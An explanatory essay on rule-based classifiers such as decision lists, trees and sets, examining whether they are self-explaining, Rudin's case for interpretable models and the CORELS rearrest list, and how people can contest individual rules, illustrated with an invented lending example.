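# Rule-based classifiers as transparent models, and the limits of treating them as self-explaining

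## What is a rule-based classifier, and what does it mean to call one self-explaining?

A rule-based classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes by if-then rules. A lender can use one to approve or refuse loan applications, and a hospital can use one to match patients with likely diseases. Three common kinds are decision trees, decision lists and decision sets, all of which consist of conditions that a person can read, such as "income below 30,000". A neural network, by contrast, computes its output from thousands or billions of numerical parameters, few of which mean anything to a reader on their own.

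Rule-based classifiers are among the oldest models in AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes rule-based models and expert systems (programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists) as the field's previous wave, and links the problem of explaining a model's output to the techniques that came later. That problem has brought rules back into favour for decisions about credit, bail or medical treatment, where the people affected may want to know the reasons and dispute them. Some researchers go further and treat such models as self-explaining, meaning that the model's own text is a sufficient explanation of its decisions. How far that is true depends on how the rules work together and on what counts as an explanation.

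### How rules reach a decision

A rule pairs conditions with an outcome. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) represents a rule as (L, o), where L is a set of conditions joined by "and", and o is the outcome. A rule fires on a case when all its conditions hold and, in a decision list, no earlier rule has fired. A default rule has no conditions and decides the cases that no other rule covers.

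Consider a lender that decides applications with four rules, read from the top:

- R1: If the applicant has missed a payment and has an income below 30,000, refuse.
- R2: Else, if the applicant is a homeowner, approve.
- R3: Else, if the applicant has been in the job for under one year, refuse.
- R4: Else, approve.

Dana, an applicant, has never missed a payment, has an income below 30,000, does not own a home and started the current job six months ago. R1 does not fire because it requires a missed payment as well as a low income. R2 does not fire because Dana is not a homeowner. R3's condition holds, so R3 fires and the outcome is a refusal. The default rule, R4, therefore does not apply.

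This is a decision list, a format that Rivest (1987) introduced in *Learning Decision Lists*. Rivest defines it as a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each f is a set of conditions, each v is an outcome, and the last f is always true. The outcome for a case x is vⱼ, where j is the smallest number for which fⱼ(x) is true. For Dana, f₁ and f₂ are false and f₃ is true, so j is 3 and the outcome is v₃, refuse. Because the last f is always true, every applicant gets an answer. Rivest suggests reading such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, which appear near the top. The lender's general pattern is to approve; R3 makes an exception for people new in their jobs, and R2 exempts homeowners from that exception.

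A decision tree arranges the conditions as a branching series of questions. Each internal node tests one feature, each branch is an answer, and each end point, or leaf, gives an outcome. A case follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. If the lender redraws the loan list as a tree that opens with the question about missed payments, Dana, who has no missed payment, is not a homeowner, and has been in the job for under one year, reaches a leaf marked "refuse". The tree needs seven leaves because the questions about home and job must appear twice, once for people with no missed payment and once for people who missed one but earn 30,000 or more. Siala and colleagues point out that a tree is also a set of rules, one for each path, and that exactly one rule fires on any case.

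The rules in a decision set can be checked in any order, and several may apply to the same case. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) and *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) both use the simplest version, in which all the rules lead to one outcome and the default is the other. The lender's policy has this form, with two rules and a default: refuse if the applicant has missed a payment and earns below 30,000; refuse if the applicant is not a homeowner and has been in the job for under one year; otherwise approve. The second rule applies to Dana. If both rules apply to an applicant, they don't conflict, because both lead to refusal.

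Rules in a set can conflict when they lead to different outcomes. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) handles this in its definition. If a case satisfies exactly one rule, that rule determines the label. If it satisfies none, it gets a default label, and if it satisfies more than one, a tie-breaking function chooses. The user chooses both the default and the tie-breaking function. In the paper's experiments, the default was the most common class in the training data, and ties went to the rule that performed best on that data. Between 14% and 22% of cases were decided by the default or the tie-breaker. Lakkaraju and colleagues consider this infrequent, but for a person whose case is among them, the individual rules do not determine the outcome.

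Zhong and colleagues note that any tree or list can be rewritten as a decision set. When size is limited, though, the formats differ in what they can represent. Rivest proved that lists with at most k conditions per rule can represent everything that trees of depth k can, and more. The lender's policy is small enough to write in any of the three forms, and it makes the same decisions whether it is written as a list of four ordered rules, a tree with seven paths, or a decision set with two rules and a default.

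### Learned rules and written rules

The lender's four rules could have come from a credit committee or from a learning algorithm. If a committee wrote them, somebody chose the 30,000 threshold and can explain why. An algorithm would derive the rules from past cases with known outcomes, such as borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. To grow a tree, the usual method picks the condition that best separates the outcomes, splits the cases on it, and repeats this within each group until the groups are uniform or further splits add nothing. The threshold would then be the value that best separated the cases at one of those splits.

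Readers cannot always tell whether a person made up a rule or an algorithm learned it from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a three-rule model that predicts, from a person's age and number of past crimes, whether the police will arrest that person again. The algorithm CORELS produced this model by searching data for if-then patterns, but it looks like a rule of thumb that someone made up without data. Rudin reports that it predicts as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use widely and that requires more than 130 factors.

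The origin of the rules can also matter legally. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the definition of an "AI system" determines the scope of the European Union's AI Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) notes that, under recital 12 of the Act, the definition should not cover systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A committee's loan list might therefore fall outside the Act while an identical list from a learning algorithm falls inside it. The boundary is not firm, however, and Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, finds recital 12 contradictory on human-written rules and the guidelines even more so.

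### Four claims in one word

In the best-known case for self-explaining models, Rudin writes that they "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Post-hoc explanation instead uses a separate method to account for a model's decision afterwards. If that account agrees with the model nine times in ten, it is wrong the tenth time, and the reader cannot tell which time that is. Rudin argues that an account that always agreed would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. A rule list avoids this mismatch because the computer runs the same rules that people read.

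Similar statements are common. The survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) uses the term "self-explanatory models". Another survey, *Trustworthy AI* (2021), treats following a decision tree's path from root to leaf as both making the prediction and explaining it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, trace such claims back to the origins of machine learning. However, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified, and cites the example of attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight the words of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

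Verifying the claim for rules is difficult while it stays in one piece, because "self-explaining" can mean at least four things:

1. A reader can trace how the model reached a decision.
2. The rule that fired is the reason for the decision.
3. A reader who has the rules understands the model as a whole.
4. The rules show that the decision is justified.

Dana's refusal is easy to trace. Anyone with the list and the four facts about Dana can repeat the steps and arrive at R3.

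It is less obvious that R3 is the reason. In the list, the rule that fired has only one condition, the short time in the job. The equivalent decision set gives two conditions, no home and a short time in the job, and the path through the tree adds a third, the absence of a missed payment. Dana therefore gets three different answers to "why?" from models that make exactly the same decisions. Zhong and colleagues hold that the satisfied rule of a decision set can serve directly as a faithful explanation, but their definition of "faithful" lets a lender add other true facts to the rule so that competitors cannot easily copy the model. If the rule is "income below 5,000", the lender may report "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under", and an applicant could easily conclude that age mattered. A stricter standard, which logicians call a sufficient reason, requires a smallest set of facts that guarantees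 the decision whatever the other facts are. Ordyniak and colleagues show that computing some kinds of explanation can be prohibitively hard even when the whole model is visible. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, conclude that so-called interpretable models still need explaining.

The standard vocabulary for understanding a model as a whole comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part makes sense by itself, such as a tree node described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether one can prove that training will reach a unique solution.

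Lipton also observes that a tree's simulatability can refer to the size of the whole tree or to the length of the path a single case takes, and that the size may grow much faster than the path. In a balanced tree with ten questions on every path, following one applicant takes ten steps, while reading the whole model means reading 1,024 paths. A reader may therefore be able to trace each decision without understanding the model as a whole. Lipton denies that rule-based systems and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three senses and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Rudin would accept some such limit, since Rudin treats sparsity as a useful measure of interpretability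 because people can handle only about seven items at once. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also include the audience in their definition of explainability, since readers differ, and a list that a loan officer finds clear may not be clear to Dana.

None of Lipton's three senses concerns whether a decision is justified. Dana can simulate the loan list, understand every condition in it and know how an algorithm learned it, and still not know whether people who are new in their jobs repay less often, or whether it is fair to refuse them for it.

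### Contesting, recourse and justifying the model

The explanation Dana needs depends on what Dana wants to do with it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate three purposes that writers on explanation often treat as one.

To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and should be reversed. If Dana started the job fourteen months ago and the lender's file has the wrong date, Dana can demand that the lender correct the file and run the list again. R3 then no longer fires, and R4 approves the loan. Huang and Grote describe the relationship between applicant and lender as adversarial. The applicant suspects an error, and the lender may have little interest in helping to find it.

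Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. In this case the file is correct and Dana waits. After six more months in the job, R3 will not fire and Dana will be approved, provided that the lender still uses the same list and Dana has not missed a payment, which on a low income would trigger R1. The setting is cooperative because Dana accepts the refusal as sound and the rules as given. Huang and Grote stress that information suited to recourse is often useless for contesting a decision. Advice on recourse must concern things a person can change, whereas strong grounds for contesting often involve things a person cannot, such as race or age. A lender that only tells refused applicants how to improve their chances also assumes, without argument, that its refusals were right.

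Justification, in Huang and Grote's usage, concerns the model as a whole and everyone subject to it. Justifying the loan list means showing that it is reliable, that it treats groups of applicants fairly, and that the lender should be using it at all. The developers and the lender have to show this, since checking a model's reliability takes data and statistical training that an applicant cannot be expected to have. An applicant who contests a decision has to find the error in it. This is a separate task, because a list with an excellent overall record can still refuse Dana over a wrong date, and a list that nobody should be using may give Dana the same answer as a better one would.

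Huang and Grote limit their account to fully automated decisions. If a loan officer reads the list's output and then decides, Dana also has to find out how the officer interpreted it, which the four rules don't show.

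## Why are rules proposed as models that people can contest?

To show that a decision was wrong, a person needs something definite to check it against. Rules serve this purpose in court, where a judge applies a rule to the facts and the losing side can dispute either the facts or the rule. In *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, Bayamlıoğlu (2018) applies this idea to automated decisions, proposing that people can contest a decision when they can verify it against the rules that operate in the system.

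Bayamlıoğlu looks for those rules in the choice of evidence and in the step from a result to its consequence. A health insurer that treats an online search for deep fryers as a sign of a bad diet has in effect adopted a rule about evidence, and a customer can object that the search proves very little. The score a borrower needs to get a loan is a rule of the second kind. In theory, anyone can rewrite a rational decision in if-then form and inspect both kinds of rule. Machine learning makes this hard in practice, because a system may merge many variables into features that have no ordinary meaning, or rely on odd correlations, such as one between the length of a person's screen name and their credit risk.

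Nobody has to reconstruct the reason for a refusal under the lender's list from the previous section. R3 specifies both the evidence (under one year in the job) and the consequence (refusal), so Dana can contest either.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues for readable models by describing the problems with black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. Organisations that use black boxes often add post-hoc explanations. Rudin first claims that these explanations can misrepresent the models they describe.

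An explanation can disagree with the model it explains, and even one that matches every prediction can give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a risk tool used by courts. The simple model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A defendant who relied on ProPublica's model might therefore use an appeal to contest a reason that COMPAS never used.

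Explanation software can also go wrong in ways that a recipient would not notice. LIME, a popular tool, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around that case. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports finding during development that the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation. The researchers caught the mistake and wrote a test to guard against it, but an applicant who had only the explanation could not have caught it.

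Rudin's second claim is that a rule model avoids all this because its text is the model. Readers can also see what the text leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short model also has fewer inputs to get wrong. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more entries for COMPAS, over half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain one, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

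Rudin's third claim is that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy when the data are structured and the features meaningful, as in a table with columns for income and age. This matters to a lender, which might otherwise reject readable rules for fear of making too many bad loans. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while much larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, although the interpretable model that won a prize was additive and did not use rules. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

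Rudin allows that some high-stakes tasks may need a black box, but reports never having encountered such a task. The resulting policy proposal would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### The rearrest list

The best-known test of the third claim uses court records from Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took ProPublica's data on people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. After removing incomplete records they had 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this decision list:

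- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict rearrest.
- Else, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Else, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Else, predict no rearrest.

Rudin's text describes the list as using only age and past crimes, but the first rule also uses sex.

CORELS differs from most rule learners in that it can prove that no better list exists, by a standard fixed in advance. It gives each list d a score, and lower is better:

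R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

Here ℓ(d) is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is the penalty for each rule. For the rearrest data, Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005. With 6,217 people in each training set, an extra rule had to prevent at least 32 errors to be included.

Checking every list is impractical, because the roughly 122 candidate conditions allow nearly 1.8 million lists of three rules alone. CORELS instead builds lists from the top and drops any beginning that can't lead to a better list than the best found so far. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5% of all the people in the data. The penalty for two rules brings that to 0.355. Later rules can't correct those errors, because the first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, and each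 further rule adds to the penalty. Every list that starts with those two rules must therefore score at least 0.355, so CORELS discards them all without checking each one. The algorithm also keeps only the best ordering of any given set of conditions. Once no beginnings remain to explore, the best list found is provably optimal. Rudin reports that this took under a minute on the Broward data.

The certificate establishes that a rule list is optimal only for the training data, candidate conditions and penalty used. Angelino and colleagues themselves replaced ProPublica's three age bands with finer ones for young adults, and the proof does not show whether those were the right bands to give the algorithm.

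To measure accuracy on new people, they trained CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. The lists varied slightly from round to round, mainly in their age bands, and averaged 66.5% accuracy. COMPAS averaged 66.0% when a score of five or more out of ten counted as a prediction of rearrest. This half-point gap is much smaller than the variation in accuracy between rounds. Both figures are modest, since predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

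COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy, though this result is often taken as proof that it does not. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison does show that secrecy and 130 questions did not make COMPAS more accurate. Better evidence on complexity comes from other tests on the same data, in which Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between CORELS and several complex learned models, including random forests, which combine the votes of many trees.

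The list is published so that people can easily object to it. It predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Nobody needs statistical training to see this or to argue that a court should not treat people differently because of their sex. If told that accuracy requires the difference, the man could also point to a second list. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it produced a two-rule list that predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, and it does not flag the 19-year-old man.

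Other objections require information beyond the rules themselves. CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predict rearrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although the CORELS list has no rule about race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal record may account for this, since Black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A reader might guess at such a disparity from the rules, but measuring it required records of who was actually charged again. The list also lacks Bayamlıoğlu's second kind of rule, since it predicts rearrest but doesn't specify what a judge should do about the prediction.

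### What readable rules cost in accuracy now

The Broward result is dated, because both sides of the comparison have improved since. The usual way of growing a decision tree is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an earlier question. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which greedy trees were less accurate than optimal ones by one to two percentage points on average, and by as many as ten on some datasets. Comparisons that used a greedy tree to represent all interpretable models therefore made those models look worse than they are. Finding the optimal tree used to be very slow. The paper's method searches thoroughly near the root, where a bad question does the most harm, and greedily further down. On a bike-rental dataset it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an earlier optimal method, with almost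 no loss of accuracy.

Sparse trees also perform well compared with other interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared seven classification methods on 79 datasets, and the scores overlapped so much that no stable ranking emerged. Explainable boosting machines, which mostly add up a separate contribution from each feature, did slightly better than the rest. The benchmark included no black-box models, so it cannot settle Rudin's third claim.

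Black-box models for tables have meanwhile become more accurate. The usual benchmark was boosted trees, which add together many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Tabular foundation models now often beat them. These are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, so they can take in a new table with known outcomes and make predictions without further training. *TabTune* (2025) puts their advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. The gains appear mostly on small and medium-sized tables, according to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). They weaken one of Rudin's supporting arguments, that no algorithm clearly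 dominates on this kind of data.

Rule learners can close some of the gap by producing larger models, but these are harder to read. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), a new rule learner reached 79.2% accuracy across 30 datasets with about forty rules, and a deeper version reached 83.2%. Forty rules is far beyond Rudin's limit of about seven items. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) offers one version that averages eight models of 120 rules each and another, meant for explanation, with 40 rules in total. The larger version's 960 rules are all if-then statements, but I doubt Dana could make much use of them.

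Those who doubt Rudin's third claim mostly accept that complexity doesn't guarantee accuracy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree, but hold that a trade-off does appear in some situations. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says this happens when the pattern to be learned is complex, the data cover a wide range of values, and there are enough data to support a complex model. Results from particular fields are mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models outperformed models such as decision trees and decision lists by a limited margin. It also describes research in public policy settings that found neither a direct trade-off nor a built-in advantage in explainability for interpretable models.

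*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* is a more direct challenge, disputing the first claim as well as the third. Its black box scored 0.917 on a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is perfect, and an interpretable additive model scored 0.900. Predictions rebuilt from the black box's explanations came close to the black box's own, so the paper favours keeping the accurate model and explaining it afterwards. That policy is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a model's general behaviour. It helps Dana less, because the explanation of a single refusal can be badly wrong even when the rebuilt predictions are close on average.

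On present evidence, the loss in accuracy is often small, but calling it a "myth" is too strong. Even a small loss can matter, since two percentage points across 10,000 loan applications is 200 more wrong decisions. But benchmarks treat the recorded facts as correct and count errors before anyone has complained. If readable rules help applicants find wrong dates and missing payments, some of those 200 errors may be corrected, and benchmarks would not count those corrections.

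Black-box models can also help to write the rules. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026), foundation models generated candidate patterns, and CORELS and a similar program built classifiers from a selection of them. The foundation models generated far fewer candidates than a standard exhaustive search, and the classifiers trailed by only 1.5%. This fits Rudin's view that black-box models are useful for exploring data, so long as they don't make the final decision.

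A language model could take the same role, proposing conditions or writing a whole list. Once the lender adopted that list, the list alone would decide each application, and Dana could trace a refusal exactly as before. But an income threshold of 30,000 might come from lending advice in the model's training text rather than from data on the lender's own borrowers. The lender would therefore have to test the list on past loans before relying on it, whereas CORELS does this testing while building a list.

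### Using rules to check a black box

An organisation that wants the extra accuracy of a black box might argue that people can contest its decisions without seeing inside it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, notes that some challenges may not require the internal logic. A counterfactual explanation, for example, tells an applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had 1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that many such changes may exist and that the lender cannot know which is easiest for the applicant. This objection concerns recourse. An applicant who wants to contest the decision learns from the explanation that debt counted, but not whether the lender was entitled to count it that way.

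In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue that explaining a decision and contesting it are different tasks, since an account of how a system reached a result may not reveal whether it broke any regulations. They propose leaving the black box in place and writing a separate set of rules, a "compliance contract", that its decisions must satisfy. When someone contests a decision, the organisation checks it against the contract.

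Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose automated pricing system raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first responded to complaints by saying that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority considered that irrelevant, though it eventually cleared the company. The researchers show how lawyers and programmers could turn the authority's concerns into rules that a computer can check. For example, cheaper fare tiers must sell out before more expensive ones open, and a tier's price must stay within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. A passenger could then dispute a fare without anyone having to explain the pricing model.

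To check a past decision this way, the airline would need records of when each tier sold out, what prices it set, and which version of the algorithm was running at the time. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where the regulations are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. They also suggest that checking only contested decisions may take fewer resources than checking all of them. A violation that nobody complains about could then go unnoticed.

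The contract also limits what a complaint can achieve. If Dana's lender used a black box, its contract might require job dates to match the employer's records, and the check would then reveal a wrong date. But a complaint that six months in a job is poor evidence about repayment would fail unless the contract had a rule on the relevance of evidence. The organisation drafts the contract, ideally with regulators and users. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that once a regulator has accepted the contract, showing that a decision followed it is enough to dismiss a complaint that the decision was unlawful.

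## How can someone contest a single rule, and what follows if they win?

An applicant who can read the loan list can contest part of a rule instead of objecting to the refusal as a whole. A rule's conditions, its outcome and its place among the other rules can each be wrong in different ways. Which part the applicant contests determines what they have to prove and whether winning changes one decision or hundreds.

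### Seven objections to the loan list

The simplest objection is that a recorded fact is false. Under R1, a low income and a missed payment lead to refusal, so someone who always paid on time can use bank statements to show that the rule doesn't apply to them. This evidence concerns one person, who can often obtain it, and nobody has to discuss whether R1 is a good rule.

A person who objects to a threshold accepts the facts about their case but disputes the cutoff. For example, an applicant who has missed a payment and earns 29,900 may ask why the cutoff is 30,000. Being close to it proves little, since every threshold separates people who are nearly alike. The objection would be stronger if borrowers just below 30,000 repaid as reliably as those just above it, or if the learning algorithm chose a different threshold when trained on slightly different data. Only the lender is likely to have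 the records for such tests.

A condition can also be irrelevant or unlawful. To show that time in a job has no bearing on repayment, Dana again needs evidence about many borrowers. To argue that R3 is unlawful, Dana would cite a legal rule, possibly along with figures on whom R3 refuses. If most of the people refused are parents returning to work, for example, R3 might break the law even if it predicts defaults accurately, so accuracy alone would not be a defence.

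Sometimes a rule is reasonable but lacks an exception. If another company bought Dana's employer six months ago and gave all the staff new contracts, the start date in Dana's file is correct, even though Dana has done the same work for nine years. Old payslips would prove that. Dana would also have to argue that R3 exists to screen out people with unsettled incomes and so should not apply here. The list doesn't help with this argument because it doesn't state R3's purpose.

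Even if a rule's conditions are relevant, they may not justify its outcome. A short time in a job might justify a smaller loan or requiring a guarantor, but not a refusal. Dana could support this by showing that the lender offers such terms to other risky borrowers.

Someone who meets the conditions of two rules can object to their order. A homeowner with a missed payment and a low income satisfies both R1 and R2, and is refused the loan only because R1 comes first. Swapping the two rules would change the decision only for such homeowners, so the relevant evidence is how often they repay.

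The default rule, R4, approves loans, so applicants have no reason to contest it, though a regulator might. If the lender instead listed its grounds for approval and refused everyone else, an applicant refused by default would have no condition to dispute and would have to show that similar people usually repay. If the lender had always refused such people, it would have no record of whether they repay.

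### Premises, steps and rival conclusions

Argumentation theory, the formal study of how arguments support and defeat one another, sorts objections by the part of an argument they attack. R3's refusal of Dana is an argument with one premise, that Dana has been in the job for under one year, and a conclusion, that the lender should refuse. The rule is the step between them. An opponent can deny the premise (undermining), accept the premise but deny that it supports the conclusion (undercutting), or argue separately for the opposite conclusion (rebutting).

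Proving that a recorded fact is false undermines the argument by removing one of its premises. Most other objections, such as complaints about a threshold, an irrelevant condition, a missing exception or an excessive outcome, undercut the argument by accepting the facts but denying that they lead to refusal. A complaint about the default also undercuts the argument, by denying that the default outcome follows when no other rule applies.

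Rebutting a rule is harder with a fixed list. If Dana points to twelve years of rent paid on time, that is an argument for approval, but it doesn't challenge R3 itself, and the list has no rule about rent that would let it count. R2 does give homeowners an argument for approval, and its place in the list determines in advance that it overrides R3 and is overridden by R1. Someone who objects to the order is therefore disputing which of two opposing arguments should prevail.

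In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish contesting a model's output for one person, contesting how the model reached that output, and contesting the model in general. In their example, a bank lends only to people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant can object to a refusal without knowing the reason for it. If she can see the rules, she can object that they treat her parental leave as a career break. A regulator can object to the definition of continuous employment itself, even without having applied for a loan. Leofante and colleagues argue that an explanation that only names "career breaks" as the decisive feature gives weaker grounds for objecting than the rules do, because it doesn't show how the model used that feature.

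They set aside objections to the input data as trivial because correcting the data doesn't change the model. The correction is trivial computationally, but persuading a lender that its records are wrong may be the hardest part of the dispute for the applicant.

### Turning "unless" into a target

*A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* introduces a formalism that makes explicit where someone can attack a rule. It consists of rules, assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument derives a claim from the rules and may rest on assumptions. One argument attacks another when its claim is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

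A courtroom example comes from De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2023), in *ABA Learning via ASP*. A defendant is innocent unless guilty:

- innocent(X) ← defendant(X), not_guilty(X)

The arrow means "if", not_guilty(X) is an assumption, and its contrary is guilty(X). A witness against Mary provides an argument for guilty(Mary), which attacks the argument for her innocence. The rule about witnesses can also have an "unless" clause, for example "unless the witness is a liar". Proof that the witness lies then defeats the attack and restores the conclusion that Mary is innocent.

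The loan list contains "unless" clauses as well, hidden in the word "else". R3 refuses people who are new in their jobs unless they own a home, because R2 would already have approved homeowners. Written as assumption-based argumentation, this part of the list becomes:

- refuse(X) ← under_one_year(X), no_exception(X)
- exception(X) ← homeowner(X)

Here no_exception(X) is an assumption with the contrary exception(X). To defeat the refusal, Dana needs an argument for exception(Dana). Dana does not own a home, but could propose a further rule after the company takeover:

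- exception(X) ← same_work_before_takeover(X)

If the lender accepts this rule, Dana has a successful attack on the refusal, and the rest of R3 stays as it was.

What can be contested also depends on whoever drafts the rules, because in this formalism an attack can only target an assumption. A rule without one is immune, and so is a plain fact. If the lender enters "missed payment" as a plain fact, nobody can attack it within the system. To make it contestable, the lender would have to write a rule saying that an applicant has missed a payment if the record shows one and the record is correct, and mark "the record is correct" as an assumption. A bank statement could then support the contrary of that assumption.

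When rules lead to opposite conclusions, the result can remain undecided. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set. Each stable extension is a coherent way to settle the dispute, but there may be more than one. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) gives the example of a person who votes Democrat unless Republican and Republican unless Democrat, which produces two stable extensions with opposite answers. The same would happen to a homeowner with a missed payment and a low income if R1 and R2 were each an exception to the other. A decision list avoids this because the order of its rules always determines which conclusion prevails, even if no one can justify that order.

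### Omar proves his point and is still without a loan

Omar has a missed payment on record, a low income and six months in his job. The lender refuses him under R1. He then proves that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, so the lender corrects his file and runs the list again. R1 no longer fires, and R2 does not fire because Omar does not own a home. R3 fires, so the lender refuses him again.

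Omar won his argument, but the lender could still refuse him under R3 because he did not own a home and was new in his job, regardless of his payment record. He could not have learned this from a letter that cited only R1. With the full list of rules, he could have traced his case again without the missed payment and contested R3 in the same complaint.

The correction does improve his prospects. With the missed payment on file, R1 would have kept refusing him while he earned less than 30,000, however long he stayed in his job. Now R4 will approve him in six months if nothing else changes.

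Nobody else's decision changes, because Omar disputed a fact about himself. But a false fact can require corrections well beyond one case. If the lender's software had confused many customers who share a name, correcting only Omar's file would leave the others with false records.

### Deleting R1 for everyone

Suppose instead that the lender accepts that R1 is unjustified and deletes it. The 120 people R1 had refused (these figures are invented) now go on to the later rules. R2 approves 40 of them because they own homes. R4 approves 30 who do not own homes but have been in their jobs for at least a year. R3 refuses the remaining 50, who do not own homes and have been in their jobs for less than a year. Omar is one of these 50, even if nobody ever corrects his record.

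Deleting a rule from a list affects only the people on whom it fired, since everyone else reaches the same rule as before. What happens to those people depends on the rules below it. Deleting R1 helps 70 people. If a tenant persuaded the lender to delete R2 because it unfairly favours homeowners, no tenant would benefit. The only change would be that R3 would refuse homeowners who are new in their jobs.

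The lender cannot simply delete a leaf from a tree, because the people who reach it would be left without a decision. It could relabel the leaf "approve", which would approve all 120 people, including the 50 whom R3 refuses in the list. It could remove the income question and send everyone with a missed payment on to the questions about home and job, which gives the same result as deleting R1 from the list. Or it could prune the tree by replacing the income question with a single leaf, which would also decide the applications of people who missed a payment but earn 30,000 or more, whose treatment nobody had contested.

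In the lender's decision set, deleting the rule about missed payments and low income has the same effect as in the list. The other rule still refuses 50 people, and the default approves 70. The invented figures show how much the choice of repair matters for the same 120 people:

| Change to the model | Now approved | Still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Put R2 above R1 in the list | 40 | 80 |
| Delete R1 from the list | 70 | 50 |
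| Delete the matching rule from the decision set | 70 | 50 |
| Relabel the matching leaf of the tree "approve" | 120 | 0 |

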